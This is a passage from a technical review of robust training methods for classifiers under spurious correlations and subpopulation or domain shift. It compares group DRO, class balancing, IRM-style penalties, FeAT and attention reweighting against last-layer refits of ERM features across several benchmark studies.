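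If the representation already contains both features in separate neurons, as in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, group DRO can lower the minority's loss just by reducing the last-layer weights on the spurious neurons. As that loss approaches the other groups' losses, the minority's weight in the objective stops growing, so the objective no longer pushes the earlier layers harder to change.

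This would explain why a regularized network changes its last layer more than its representation, but it is a conjecture. None of these papers proves that gradient descent divides its changes this way, and all the layers train at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found that core and spurious features may not separate cleanly when they are similarly complex or when data are limited. If they don't, a new last layer could not remove the spurious feature without losing part of the core one, and group DRO might change the representation more.

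## The same comparison for other training objectives

Group DRO is one of many training objectives meant to protect small groups or unfamiliar domains. If it mostly changes the last layer because ERM has already learned the core feature, other robust objectives should do the same wherever ERM has learned it. Class balancing fits this prediction when the problem is a spurious correlation or a rare class. Invariance penalties, which favor a single classifier that is optimal in every domain, seem to fit too, but the evidence is less direct. The prediction is much weaker when the test data contain kinds of examples that are rare or absent in training. A few methods do raise the score after a refit, by altering the training images or pushing the network to find new features.

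### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

For *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained over 10,000 networks to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for every algorithm and reran the best setting with three seeds. Their comparison therefore avoids the unequal tuning in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments.

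A subpopulation shift is a change, between training and test data, in how common different kinds of example are. To separate the types, Yang and colleagues describe an input by its core feature c and its attributes a, which are other properties such as the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label y into three factors:

P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

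The first factor is the evidence from the core feature, which is assumed to be the same in training and test data. The second is the evidence from the attributes, and the third is how common the label is. In the earlier two-feature example, ERM gave the spurious feature a weight of 2.94 because of the second factor.

| Shift | What is wrong with the training data | Datasets with only this shift |
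|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one label, but not in the test data | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than others | MIMICNotes (deaths predicted from clinical notes) |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are much rarer than others within a label | MultiNLI, MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) |
| Attribute generalization | Some attribute values in the test data never occur | ImageNetBG, Living17 (both from ImageNet) |

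The other six datasets combine several shifts, and Yang and colleagues classified each by its dominant shift. They put MultiNLI under attribute imbalance, whereas Izmailov and colleagues treated its negation words as a spurious feature.

The formula suggests why a new last layer would help with the first two shifts. The last layer can cancel a misleading attribute by changing its weights, and it can correct for rare labels by changing its constant term. Under attribute imbalance, the last layer may have no such error to correct. If photographs taken at night are equally rare for every label, darkness is not evidence for any label. The problem is in the representation, because the network has few examples from which to learn what the core feature looks like in the dark.

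### Balancing the representation and the classifier separately

To find out where the gains come from, Yang and colleagues divided each network into a feature extractor and a classifier. They trained each part in three ways:

- on uniformly drawn examples, as in ERM
- on samples with equal numbers from each group
- on all examples, weighted by the inverse of their group's size

They could then change how they trained one part while keeping the other part's training the same. The table gives the resulting change in WGA relative to ERM, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets assigned to each shift.

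| Shift | Balanced training of the representation | Balanced training of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

As with group DRO, all of the improvement for spurious correlation and class imbalance comes from balancing the classifier rather than the representation. For attribute imbalance, the small gain comes from balancing the representation, and for attribute generalization, neither change helps. Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM features are good enough only for certain shifts, which they present as a correction to the broader claims of Izmailov and colleagues.

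#### Balancing by class instead of by group

The split is complicated because Yang and colleagues report results without group labels unless they specify otherwise. In that setting, their balanced methods equalize classes. Group DRO, for example, minimizes the loss of the worst class. The experiment above most likely equalized classes too.

Without group labels, hyperparameters and checkpoints also had to be chosen by worst-class accuracy, which worked surprisingly well. On six datasets, stopping training at the best worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points compared with an ideal choice, while stopping at the best overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points.

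The table's scores for complete methods show how much class balancing could help. Class resampling draws every class equally often while training the whole network. Classifier retraining trains the network by ERM, then retrains only the last layer on class-balanced samples.

| Dataset | Shifts | ERM | Class resampling | Classifier retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
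| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 74.1 | 69.6 |
| MIMICNotes | Class imbalance | 80.4 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| CheXpert | Class and attribute imbalance | 41.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.5 | 68.1 |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalization | 76.8 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| Living17 | Attribute generalization | 27.7 | 31.4 | 31.1 |

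On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, both methods add about 33 points, so also balancing the earlier layers gains nothing. CelebA is the only dataset here where training the whole network looks clearly better, by 4.5 points, and even there a balanced refit reached 73.7%, almost level with resampling. Averaged over all 12 datasets, WGA was 59.9% for ERM, 64.3% for class resampling, 64.5% for group DRO, 66.1% for classifier retraining and 66.2% for the balanced refit.

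The zero for the classifier under attribute imbalance is less convincing. Balancing the classes hardly affects MultiNLI, because they are already balanced. When Izmailov and colleagues balanced its groups instead and refit the classifier, ERM's WGA rose by 5.1 points. Some of what Yang and colleagues attribute to the type of shift may therefore come from the missing group labels.

The Waterbirds results support the same conclusion. Classifier retraining reached only 76.3%, and the balanced refit reached 89.0%. A likely reason is that the Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of both backgrounds within each class, so balancing its classes also balances its groups. This explanation would agree with the 2025 finding that last-layer retraining helps only when the held-out data are better balanced than the training data.

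The 1.1-point gain from a balanced representation is also weak evidence. On the two datasets that have only attribute imbalance, class resampling changed WGA by +0.4 and −1.1 points, and ERM's score on MultiNLI had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The gain is a reason to doubt that the last layer explains everything under attribute imbalance, but it doesn't establish that robust training learns better features there.

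#### Attribute values missing from the training data

Reweighting fails under attribute generalization because a group with no training examples contributes nothing to the loss, whatever its weight. Reweighting therefore cannot directly improve either part of the network for that group, and the two scores of −0.4 are not evidence that ERM's representation is adequate for such groups. Refitting on examples from those groups would test whether it is, and two of the studies below did this.

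Direct evidence thus supports the claim that balancing acts mainly through the last layer under spurious correlations and class imbalance. The claim is uncertain under attribute imbalance, and it doesn't apply to attribute generalization, where balancing produced no gain.

#### The effect on precision

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher WGA tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. This result is expected if the methods mostly move the decision boundary. Moving it so that the model predicts a rare class more often finds more of that class's members but also produces more false positives. A better representation could reduce both kinds of error, so the negative correlation fits the weighting explanation, although Yang and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

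### What an invariance penalty asks for

Many datasets come from several domains, such as photographs, drawings and clip art, and the goal is to do well on a domain that is not in the training data. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to learn a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. The representation should then exclude features whose relation to the label varies between domains.

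For example, in the standard version of ColoredMNIST, a dataset of colored digits with two classes, the digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of examples in both training domains. The color agrees with the label in 90% of examples in the first domain and 80% in the second. A classifier that uses only the color should have log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the first domain and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the second, so no single value is optimal in both. A classifier that uses only the shape should have log-odds of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both. The IRM condition therefore favors the shape, even though the color predicts the label better in each training domain.

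IRM is hard to optimize exactly, so researchers usually train with a simpler penalty called IRMv1. Let Lₑ(wφ) be the loss in domain e after multiplying the network's output φ by a number w. The objective is then

minimize over φ the sum Σₑ [ Lₑ(φ) + λ (dLₑ(wφ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

If the output already has the best scale for a domain, a small change in w barely changes the loss, and the derivative is zero. The penalty is therefore small only when the same scale is close to optimal in all domains. The number λ sets how strong the penalty is.

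The penalty applies to the whole network, so a successful network's accuracy might come from new features or from better weights on old ones, as with group DRO.

### Refitting ERM features for a new domain

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether networks fail on new domains because of their features or the linear classifier on top. They held out one domain at a time from datasets in DomainBed, a benchmark for this kind of problem.

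1. Train a pretrained ResNet-50 by ERM on the other domains and freeze its representation.
2. Fit a new last layer on examples from all domains, including the held-out one. They call this "cheating", since a real application would not have those examples.
3. Train a second network from end to end on all domains, again including the held-out one, as an estimate of the best achievable accuracy.
4. Test both on different images from the held-out domain.

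The new last layer improved on the best existing results by about 10 to 15%. It usually came close to the network trained end to end and sometimes beat it, though on a few domains it fell about 5 points short. Refitting the last layer of the original pretrained network, without ERM training on the other domains, did not work well. The refit therefore succeeded at least partly because of features learned in ERM training, and having many coordinates to choose from was not enough.

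This comparison gives a rough limit on how much a better objective could improve the representation. A network trained with labels from the new domain rarely did much better than a classifier refit on ERM features, and training with an invariance penalty doesn't use those labels. The limit is not strict, because a different objective might in principle beat end-to-end ERM.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also infer that a small sample from the new domain would be enough to train an excellent last layer, but their experiment does not test this. They used DomainBed's default split, which assigns 80% of each domain's images to training, so they probably refit the last layer on many labeled examples from the new domain.

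#### Finding the last layer without the new domain

A good last layer is of little use if finding it requires data from the new domain, so Rosenfeld and colleagues tried several objectives on the same frozen ERM features, this time using only the training domains. The table averages their figures for held-out-domain accuracy over the domains of each dataset.

| Objective for the last layer | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
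|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 40.1 |
| ERM, domains weighted by inverse size | 67.0 | 84.0 | 78.1 | 41.9 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 84.1 | 77.6 | 42.0 |
| Group DRO | 67.3 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 40.2 |
| DARE | 69.2 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 42.4 |

IRM and group DRO gain at most about 2 points over ERM, far less than the refit gains with data from the new domain. Simply reweighting the domains does about as well as IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM's accuracy seemed to fall as they strengthened its penalty, which suggests that its benefit came mostly from reweighting rather than invariance.

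Earlier work with DomainBed found that IRM and group DRO did 5 to 10 points worse than ERM on some DomainNet domains when used to train the whole network. On frozen features, they do slightly better than ERM on average. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that training the whole network with the robust objectives may produce worse features, or that the objectives may just be harder to optimize there. Refitting the networks trained with those objectives would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper's main experiment refits only ERM networks.

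#### The theorem behind DARE

Domain-adjusted regression (DARE), the paper's own method, rescales the features separately in each domain so that every domain has the same covariance, then fits one linear classifier to the adjusted features. A constraint keeps each domain's average representation from influencing the prediction.

In their main theorem, Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the label depends on hidden variables ε through fixed weights β*, and that the network's features in domain e are x = Aₑε. The matrix Aₑ and the mean of ε can differ between domains. The new domain may vary freely in directions where the training domains' means already vary, but only to a limited extent in other directions. Under these assumptions, they prove that DARE has the smallest possible worst-case error in the predicted log-odds.

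If the domains share a set of directions that never vary, the worst-case squared error is (1 + ρ²)‖β*‖², where ρ limits the size of the new domain's mean. This guarantee is no better than that of a classifier that assigns log-odds of zero to every input.

The theorem assumes that ERM features are a linear function of the variables that determine the label and derives how to use them, so it also does not show that those features are sufficient. The evidence for the assumption is the refit experiment.

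### What invariance penalties do to features from ERM

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* studies learned features directly in a simplified two-layer network, for which it proves that ERM learns core and spurious features together. Only the first layer is trained. Each artificial input contains a core feature that is equally reliable in every domain, a spurious feature whose reliability varies, and noise.

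The main theorem on invariance penalties shows that when a network is trained from scratch with a large λ, the IRMv1 penalty goes to zero but the network learns almost nothing of either feature. If the network's output is zero for every input, multiplying it by w changes nothing, so the loss's derivative with respect to w is zero and so is the penalty. A strong penalty can therefore keep the network near this uninformative output.

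Two further results describe what happens after ERM training, for a network without a nonlinear activation function:

- If ERM has learned both features and converged, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one.
- If ERM has learned the spurious feature but hardly any of the core one, the next IRMv1 step weakens the core feature further.

In this model, the penalty can amplify a core feature that ERM has learned but cannot recover one that ERM did not learn. Both later results cover a single training step, so a long run might behave differently. The model's second layer is fixed, so it also cannot show how a real network would divide the change between its representation and its last layer.

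#### Last layer and whole network on ColoredMNIST

The experiments in the same paper come closer to such a division. They start from ERM features on ColoredMNIST and apply each of seven penalties, once with the representation frozen and once with the whole network trainable. The test data reverse the relation between color and label, so a classifier that relies on color does worse than guessing.

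| Training after ERM | Representation frozen | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 59.8 | 67.3 |
| V-REx | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| IRMX | 64.1 | 67.0 |
| IB-IRM | 59.8 | 56.1 |
| CLOvE | 65.8 | 58.7 |
| IGA | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Fishr | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Average of the seven penalties | 63.7 | 62.6 |

With frozen ERM features, the penalties raise accuracy from 12.4% to between 59.8% and 67.7%. A network trained without the misleading color reaches 72.0%, so most of the possible improvement requires no change in the representation. Training the other layers as well raises accuracy for four penalties and lowers it for three.

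IRMv1 gains 7.5 points from training the whole network, so this penalty may well improve the features somewhat. In a second version of the dataset, where the shape is more reliable than the color, the average over the seven penalties rises from 76.5% with frozen features to 77.9% when the whole network is trained. Both gains are small beside the 51-point average gain from the last layer in the first version.

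#### Larger datasets

On CivilComments, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.5%. Continued training from the ERM features with group DRO or one of three invariance penalties reached between 68.8% and 69.5%, and a refit of the ERM representation reached 77.3%. On FMOW, the same four objectives scored between 33.0% and 33.5%, no better than ERM's 33.6%, while the refit reached 42.0%.

The refits show that the ERM representation could support higher accuracy than any of the penalties achieved. They used extra data from the shifted distribution, so they do not show that refitting is the better method under equal conditions. These experiments also did not include a balanced refit of networks trained with invariance penalties, which would match the comparison for group DRO. The argument that invariance penalties act mainly on the last layer is based on the ColoredMNIST results, the simplified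 theory and the results of Rosenfeld and colleagues for linear classifiers.

### Methods that change the score after a refit

Izmailov and colleagues showed experimentally that refit WGA depends on the choice of network and on the use of MixUp. An earlier study found training methods that help more after a refit than before it.

#### Altered training images in BREEDS

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built four tasks in which the test data contain only unseen subtypes of each class. They merged ImageNet classes into broader ones and split the original classes at random between training and test data. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognize Dalmatians. The Living17 dataset in the comparison by Yang and colleagues comes from this work.

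Human annotators lost little accuracy on the new subtypes, so the images contain enough information to recognize the broader class. Networks trained by ERM lost more than 30% in most cases. Refitting the last layer on images of the new subtypes recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy, but the networks still did worse than ones trained end to end on those subtypes.

This remaining gap differs from the near-tie that Rosenfeld and colleagues found on DomainBed, and pretraining is one possible reason. Their ResNet-50 had learned from a large general collection before ERM training, while the BREEDS tasks withhold half of the subtypes from the network. ERM's representation seems to be part of the problem when the training data lack the relevant variety.

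Santurkar and colleagues then tested four changes to the training images:

- Adversarial training finds the small change to each image that most increases the loss, and trains on the changed image.
- Erase noise hides a random block of the image.
- Gaussian noise adds a small random value to every pixel.
- Stylized training replaces the texture of images so that the network has to rely more on shape.

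Before a refit, these changes made little difference. Adversarial training and erase noise raised the share of its original accuracy that a network kept on the new subtypes by no more than a few percentage points. After a refit on the new subtypes, the advantage over ERM was often larger. On Living17, adversarially trained networks were nearly as accurate on the new subtypes after the refit as they had been on the original ones. Stylized training made the refitted networks consistently worse, which suggests that texture is useful for these tasks.

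This is the reverse of the result for group DRO, whose large lead disappeared after a refit. An improved representation with a poorly fitting last layer would produce a small difference before the refit and a larger one after it. Group DRO changes how much each training image counts, while adversarial training and erase noise change the images themselves and so make some features less useful during training. That could explain why these two methods affect the representation more. The comparison is limited because Santurkar and colleagues did not tune these methods exhaustively or include group DRO.

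#### Methods that search for additional features

Rich Feature Construction, by Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), is designed to make the network learn more features before training with a robust objective determines which ones it uses. According to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, the method trains several networks from different starting points, minimizes the worst loss over subsets of the data so that they learn different features, and then combines the features in one network.

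The same paper proposes a cheaper alternative called feature augmented training, or FeAT. After each round, it splits the training data into examples that the network classifies correctly and examples that it gets wrong. It then starts a new last layer and minimizes

maximum loss over the sets of misclassified examples + λ × total loss over the sets of correctly classified examples

The first term pushes the network to find features that explain its previous mistakes, and the second uses the earlier last layers to preserve the features the network already has. The first term has the same form as group DRO, but its groups come from the network's own errors, and the fresh last layer cannot reduce the loss just by adjusting the old weights.

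On ColoredMNIST, both methods improve the features for later use. The table averages accuracy over the same seven penalties, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Representation | Color more reliable in training | Shape more reliable in training |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, frozen | 63.7 | 76.5 |
| ERM, then trained further by each penalty | 62.6 | 77.9 |
| Rich Feature Construction, frozen | 69.4 | 78.3 |
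| FeAT, frozen | 69.5 | 82.4 |
| Trained without the misleading color | 72.0 | 86.6 |

The representation is frozen in every row except the second, so the penalties can only change how the last layer uses it. FeAT's lead of about 6 points over ERM in both versions therefore comes from a difference between their representations. In the first version, part of that difference may be due to FeAT's longer training, because the paper stopped ERM after the equivalent of one FeAT round to prevent overfitting.

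The improvement also depends on stopping after the right number of rounds. When the color was more reliable, FeAT's accuracy on the reversed test data was 11.1% after one round and 70.6% after two, but fell to 10.1% after a third because that round damaged features the network had already learned.

On larger datasets, refits show much smaller differences.

| Dataset and measure | ERM, refit | Rich Feature Construction, refit | FeAT, refit |
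|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumor images), average accuracy | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 77.3 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
| FMOW, worst-region accuracy | 42.0 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs), macro F1 | 23.2 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| Amazon (product reviews), 10th-percentile accuracy | 48.0 | 46.7 | 49.3 |

The paper describes FeAT as consistently the best at learning core features, but its lead over ERM is at most 1.6 points. That lead is on FMOW, where ERM's standard deviation is 1.9 points. The refits on Amazon and iWildCam are also doubtful measures. ERM scored higher without them (51.1 and 28.2), so they probably missed better linear classifiers on the same features.

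On CivilComments, FeAT shows almost exactly the same pattern as group DRO. ERM training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.1% when it started from FeAT features and 55.5% when it started from ERM features, but the two representations tied at 77.3% after a refit. A separate linear classifier scored 82.2 at predicting the spurious feature from the ERM representation and 79.6 from the FeAT one. FeAT may therefore have helped partly by making the spurious feature harder to decode, an effect that a balanced refit cannot detect.

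## Results in which the ERM representation falls short

In several studies, a new last layer trained on ERM features leaves accuracy on the minority groups far below accuracy on the other groups, or does worse than a method that also changes or uses earlier layers. ERM may have learned the core feature poorly in these cases, or it may have learned it in a form that a linear last layer fitted on a small balanced sample cannot use.

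Neither possibility implies that group DRO learns better features. To show that it does, a study would have to refit an ERM network and a group DRO network in the same way and find that the group DRO network performs better. None of the comparisons below does this. Two compare a refitted ERM network with a group DRO network that was not refitted, and most of the others don't include group DRO.

### Group DRO and the refit on very small datasets

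Group DRO's largest wins come from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026. Its researchers wanted conditions like those in medicine, with few images and a very strong spurious correlation. Four of their five datasets come in two versions, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, each class has a minority group of 8 training images and 2 validation images, and in the asymmetric version only one class does. The fifth dataset, Follicles, has 1,205 training images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and its smallest group has 93.

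For each dataset, the researchers trained one ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, by ERM from random weights. They then applied every correction method to that same network, including these three:

- The balanced refit retrained the last layer on 8 training images per group, or 93 per group on Follicles.
- Group DRO continued to train all layers on the whole training set, often for several hundred epochs. A weight decay of 0.1 generally worked best.
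- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) also retrained only the last layer, but on a training set enlarged with generated images.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. In Squares, an artificial dataset, the label is the brightness of a small square. The averages are calculated from the study's figures.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | ERM | Balanced refit | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
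| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 78.0 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Watermark opacity | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | Watermark opacity | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 84.4 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | Gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | Gender | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
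| Camelyon17, symmetric | Hospital | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Hospital | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | Follicle size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Average | | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 63.4 |

Group DRO has higher worst-group accuracy than the refit in seven of the nine cases, and is 12.5 points higher on average. The researchers think this is probably because group DRO can update every layer, and they add that it used the whole training set. Group DRO leads by only 2.5 points in accuracy averaged over the four groups, which they used to choose checkpoints, and the refit scores higher on this measure in four cases.

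#### Whether too few refit examples explain the result

The CFKD results suggest that the ERM representation was usually adequate even where group DRO did better, so group DRO's advantage usually didn't come from being able to change every layer. CFKD alters each image until the network changes its prediction. It then uses a second network, trained on balanced data as a stand-in for a human expert, to check whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the alteration probably affected the spurious feature, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. Most of the added images belong to minority groups.

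On symmetric Squares, retraining the last layer on this larger set gave a WGA of 88.3%, compared with 4.8% for the refit and 50.3% for group DRO. Both last-layer methods used the same ERM representation, so a missing core feature cannot explain the refit's 4.8%. CFKD equals or beats group DRO in seven of the nine cases. It has an unfair advantage because the second network supplies information from balanced data, but its results show how well a last layer can perform with these ERM features.

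Besides using a small sample, the refit hardly changed the last layer in most cases, because the ERM network already classified all 32 refit images correctly and their loss was close to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues avoid this by fitting a new last layer from scratch on held-out images. The researchers used training images instead so that every method had the same data, and they acknowledge that this probably weakened the refit. On Follicles, where the sample was larger and the ERM network initially classified only 81.6% of it correctly, the refit beat group DRO by 4.1 points.

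Scarcity does not fully explain the result, because group DRO had the same 8 images per minority group and started from the same network. Group DRO's strong weight decay may have helped, whereas the refit used no regularization. Weight decay shrinks the parameters, which makes the network less confident, raises the loss and gives training more to correct. Running group DRO on the last layer alone, with the same weight decay, would separate the effect of weight decay from the effect of training the other layers. Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison on larger datasets and found that training every layer was never better.

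Camelyon17 is the best candidate for a real weakness in ERM's features, because group DRO has higher worst-group accuracy than either last-layer method on both versions. But in accuracy averaged over the groups, CFKD leads on the symmetric version (78.7% against 72.6%) and the refit leads narrowly on the asymmetric one.

All of these figures are also noisy, because they come from one ERM network per dataset and the choice of checkpoint depended on 2 validation images per minority group. When the researchers repeated some experiments with group labels inferred by clustering, group DRO's WGA on symmetric CelebA Smiling rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, even though only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. Worse labels should not help, so even a 36-point difference can apparently be luck in this setting.

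The study is therefore good evidence against refitting on a few examples the network has already fitted, but only weak evidence against ERM's features. It is no evidence for group DRO's features, because the group DRO networks were not refitted.

### How entanglement limits a linear last layer

A refit with plenty of balanced data can still fail if the same coordinates carry both core and spurious information, which researchers call entanglement. In the earlier two-feature example, the core feature c and the spurious feature s each had their own coordinate. Suppose instead that the representation has the single coordinate

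z = c + s

A last layer can rescale z or shift the threshold, but it cannot subtract s from z. On a minority example, c averages 1 on the correct side and s contributes 1 on the wrong side, so they cancel on average and accuracy is 50%. Shifting the threshold would help one minority group only by hurting the other. When c and s were separate coordinates, refitting the last layer raised accuracy to 84%.

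A linear last layer can undo linear mixing if the representation has enough independent combinations of the features. For example, if the representation also has the coordinate c − s, adding it to c + s gives 2c, and the refit reaches 84% again. Mixing is harder to undo when the combinations are nearly identical, because their difference is then mostly noise. The last layer may fail altogether when the mixing is nonlinear, such as when a coordinate equals c in images without the spurious feature and does not depend on c in the rest.

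Linear entanglement lowers refit WGA, so if group DRO learned a less entangled representation than ERM, comparing their refits would show it. The refits nearly tied on the standard benchmarks, so either group DRO's features were about as entangled as ERM's or entanglement did not matter much there.

#### Mixed coordinates in skin-lesion networks

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for entanglement inside ERM networks. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs labeled benign or malignant, and refitted the last layer on balanced validation data. In ISIC, 46% of the benign training images show a colored patch on the patient's skin, and no malignant image has one. The researchers pasted patches onto malignant validation and test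 images to create the missing group.

| ISIC group | ERM accuracy | Accuracy after the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM, so they report that worst-group accuracy rises from 64.4% to 85.8%. By the usual definition, it rises only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch become the worst group.

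The group accuracies are weak evidence of a remaining spurious correlation. ERM missed malignant lesions about equally often with and without a patch, so the patch was probably not the reason. Only 12% of the training images are malignant, and a bias toward the larger class would produce the same errors. The refit corrected that bias but misclassified more benign lesions. The 98.6% accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch is also suspect, because every such image is artificial and the new last layer may have learned to recognize a pasted patch.

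Individual coordinates provide better evidence. The refit set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues mapped where in an image each coordinate responds. Some coordinates responded only to the lesion, and others responded only to the patch or to irrelevant areas. There were also mixed coordinates, which responded to the lesion in images without a patch but switched to the patch when there was one, much like the nonlinear example above. The refit discarded patch-only coordinates but kept some of the mixed ones, and in some images the patch still contributed to the prediction.

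Le and colleagues show examples of each type but do not count them, and they warn that activation maps may be inaccurate. They do not determine whether the logistic regression or the ERM representation is at fault. On Waterbirds, the refit raised WGA from 72.9% to 91.3%, so accuracy can be good even when some entanglement remains. They did not examine a group DRO network, whose coordinates might be just as mixed.

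#### Average pooling as a cause

A ResNet first computes a small grid of values for each coordinate of its representation, with one value per image region. Global average pooling then replaces each grid with its mean. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) identify this step as a main source of entanglement.

Let A(p) be the vector of values at position p, with P positions in the grid. A last layer with weights w computes

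w · (1/P) Σₚ A(p) = (1/P) Σₚ w · A(p)

The last layer applies the same weights at every position and averages the results. If a coordinate responds to the bird in one place and to the water in another, no choice of weights w can keep the first response and drop the second, even though the two are separate in the grid before averaging.

Chew and Wang tested this on a ten-class version of Dominoes, with a handwritten digit as the spurious feature and a photograph of an object or animal as the core feature. They replaced the photograph with one from another image and measured the change in the network's output, E_core. They did the same for the digit to get E_spu. The share of the total effect that comes from the core feature is then

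core effect percentage = average of E_core / (E_core + E_spu) × 100%

In the ERM network, this share was around 50% for many whole grids but close to 0% or 100% at many individual positions, as the pooling explanation predicts. The next table gives the share for the network's final predictions.

| Training | Core effect percentage |
|---|---|
| ERM on data without the spurious correlation | 95.6 |
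| ERM on data with the spurious correlation | 69.9 |
| Balanced refit of the last layer | 81.6 |
| Refit with one extra fully connected layer | 83.0 |
| Refit of the last layer and the last convolutional layer | 85.7 |
| Deep Attention Reweighting | 95.2 |

Chew and Wang's method, Deep Attention Reweighting, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. An attention module computes the weights from the image, so it can ignore positions that show the digit. Chew and Wang train the module and a new last layer on 1,000 balanced images and leave the rest of the ERM network unchanged. By contrast, the extra fully connected layer makes the classifier on the pooled representation more flexible but barely helps, so the linearity of the refit is not the only difficulty.

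They then compared complete methods on six datasets, using ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights. The training sets for group DRO and ERM included the 1,000 balanced images, so all methods used the same data. The table gives accuracy over all minority examples together, which can be much higher than WGA.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Balanced refit | Deep Attention Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
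| Dominoes | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Spawrious (dog breeds) | 89.2 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 | 82.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |
| Average | 71.3 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 84.4 |

Attention beats the plain refit on every dataset, by 2.7 points on average. Extra capacity does not seem to be the reason, because retraining the last convolutional layer on Spuco-Animals involves many more parameters and still does worse than attention. Attention has no advantage on colored digits, where the core and spurious features occupy the same pixels, and this also fits the pooling explanation.

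These results show that pooling discarded some of the usable information about the core feature that the ERM network had computed. A group DRO network with the same architecture averages its feature grids in the same way, so the finding doesn't favor either objective. It does mean that refitting the last layer can't measure all the usable information the network computed.

These networks had no pretraining, so it could not have supplied the core feature to both methods. Group DRO was still only 0.5 points ahead of the refitted ERM network on average, and it did better on four datasets and worse on two. Chew and Wang did not refit the group DRO networks, so this result compares complete methods rather than representations alone. Even so, it gives little reason to expect group DRO to learn much better features than ERM when training starts from scratch.

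ERM's representation was not the best available on Spuco-Animals. Training the network with spectral decoupling, a different loss designed to help it learn more features, raised accuracy after both the plain refit and the attention method.

#### Information in earlier layers

A network may also compute a useful feature in an early layer and discard it before the last one. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) tests this by fitting the new classifier on features from all layers of an ERM-trained ResNet-50. The method first fits a linear classifier on all these features at once, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features toward zero. It then trains a final classifier on the features with the largest weights. Both steps use group-balanced data.

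| Dataset | WGA, last-layer refit | WGA, all-layer refit |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 88.6 ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.5 |
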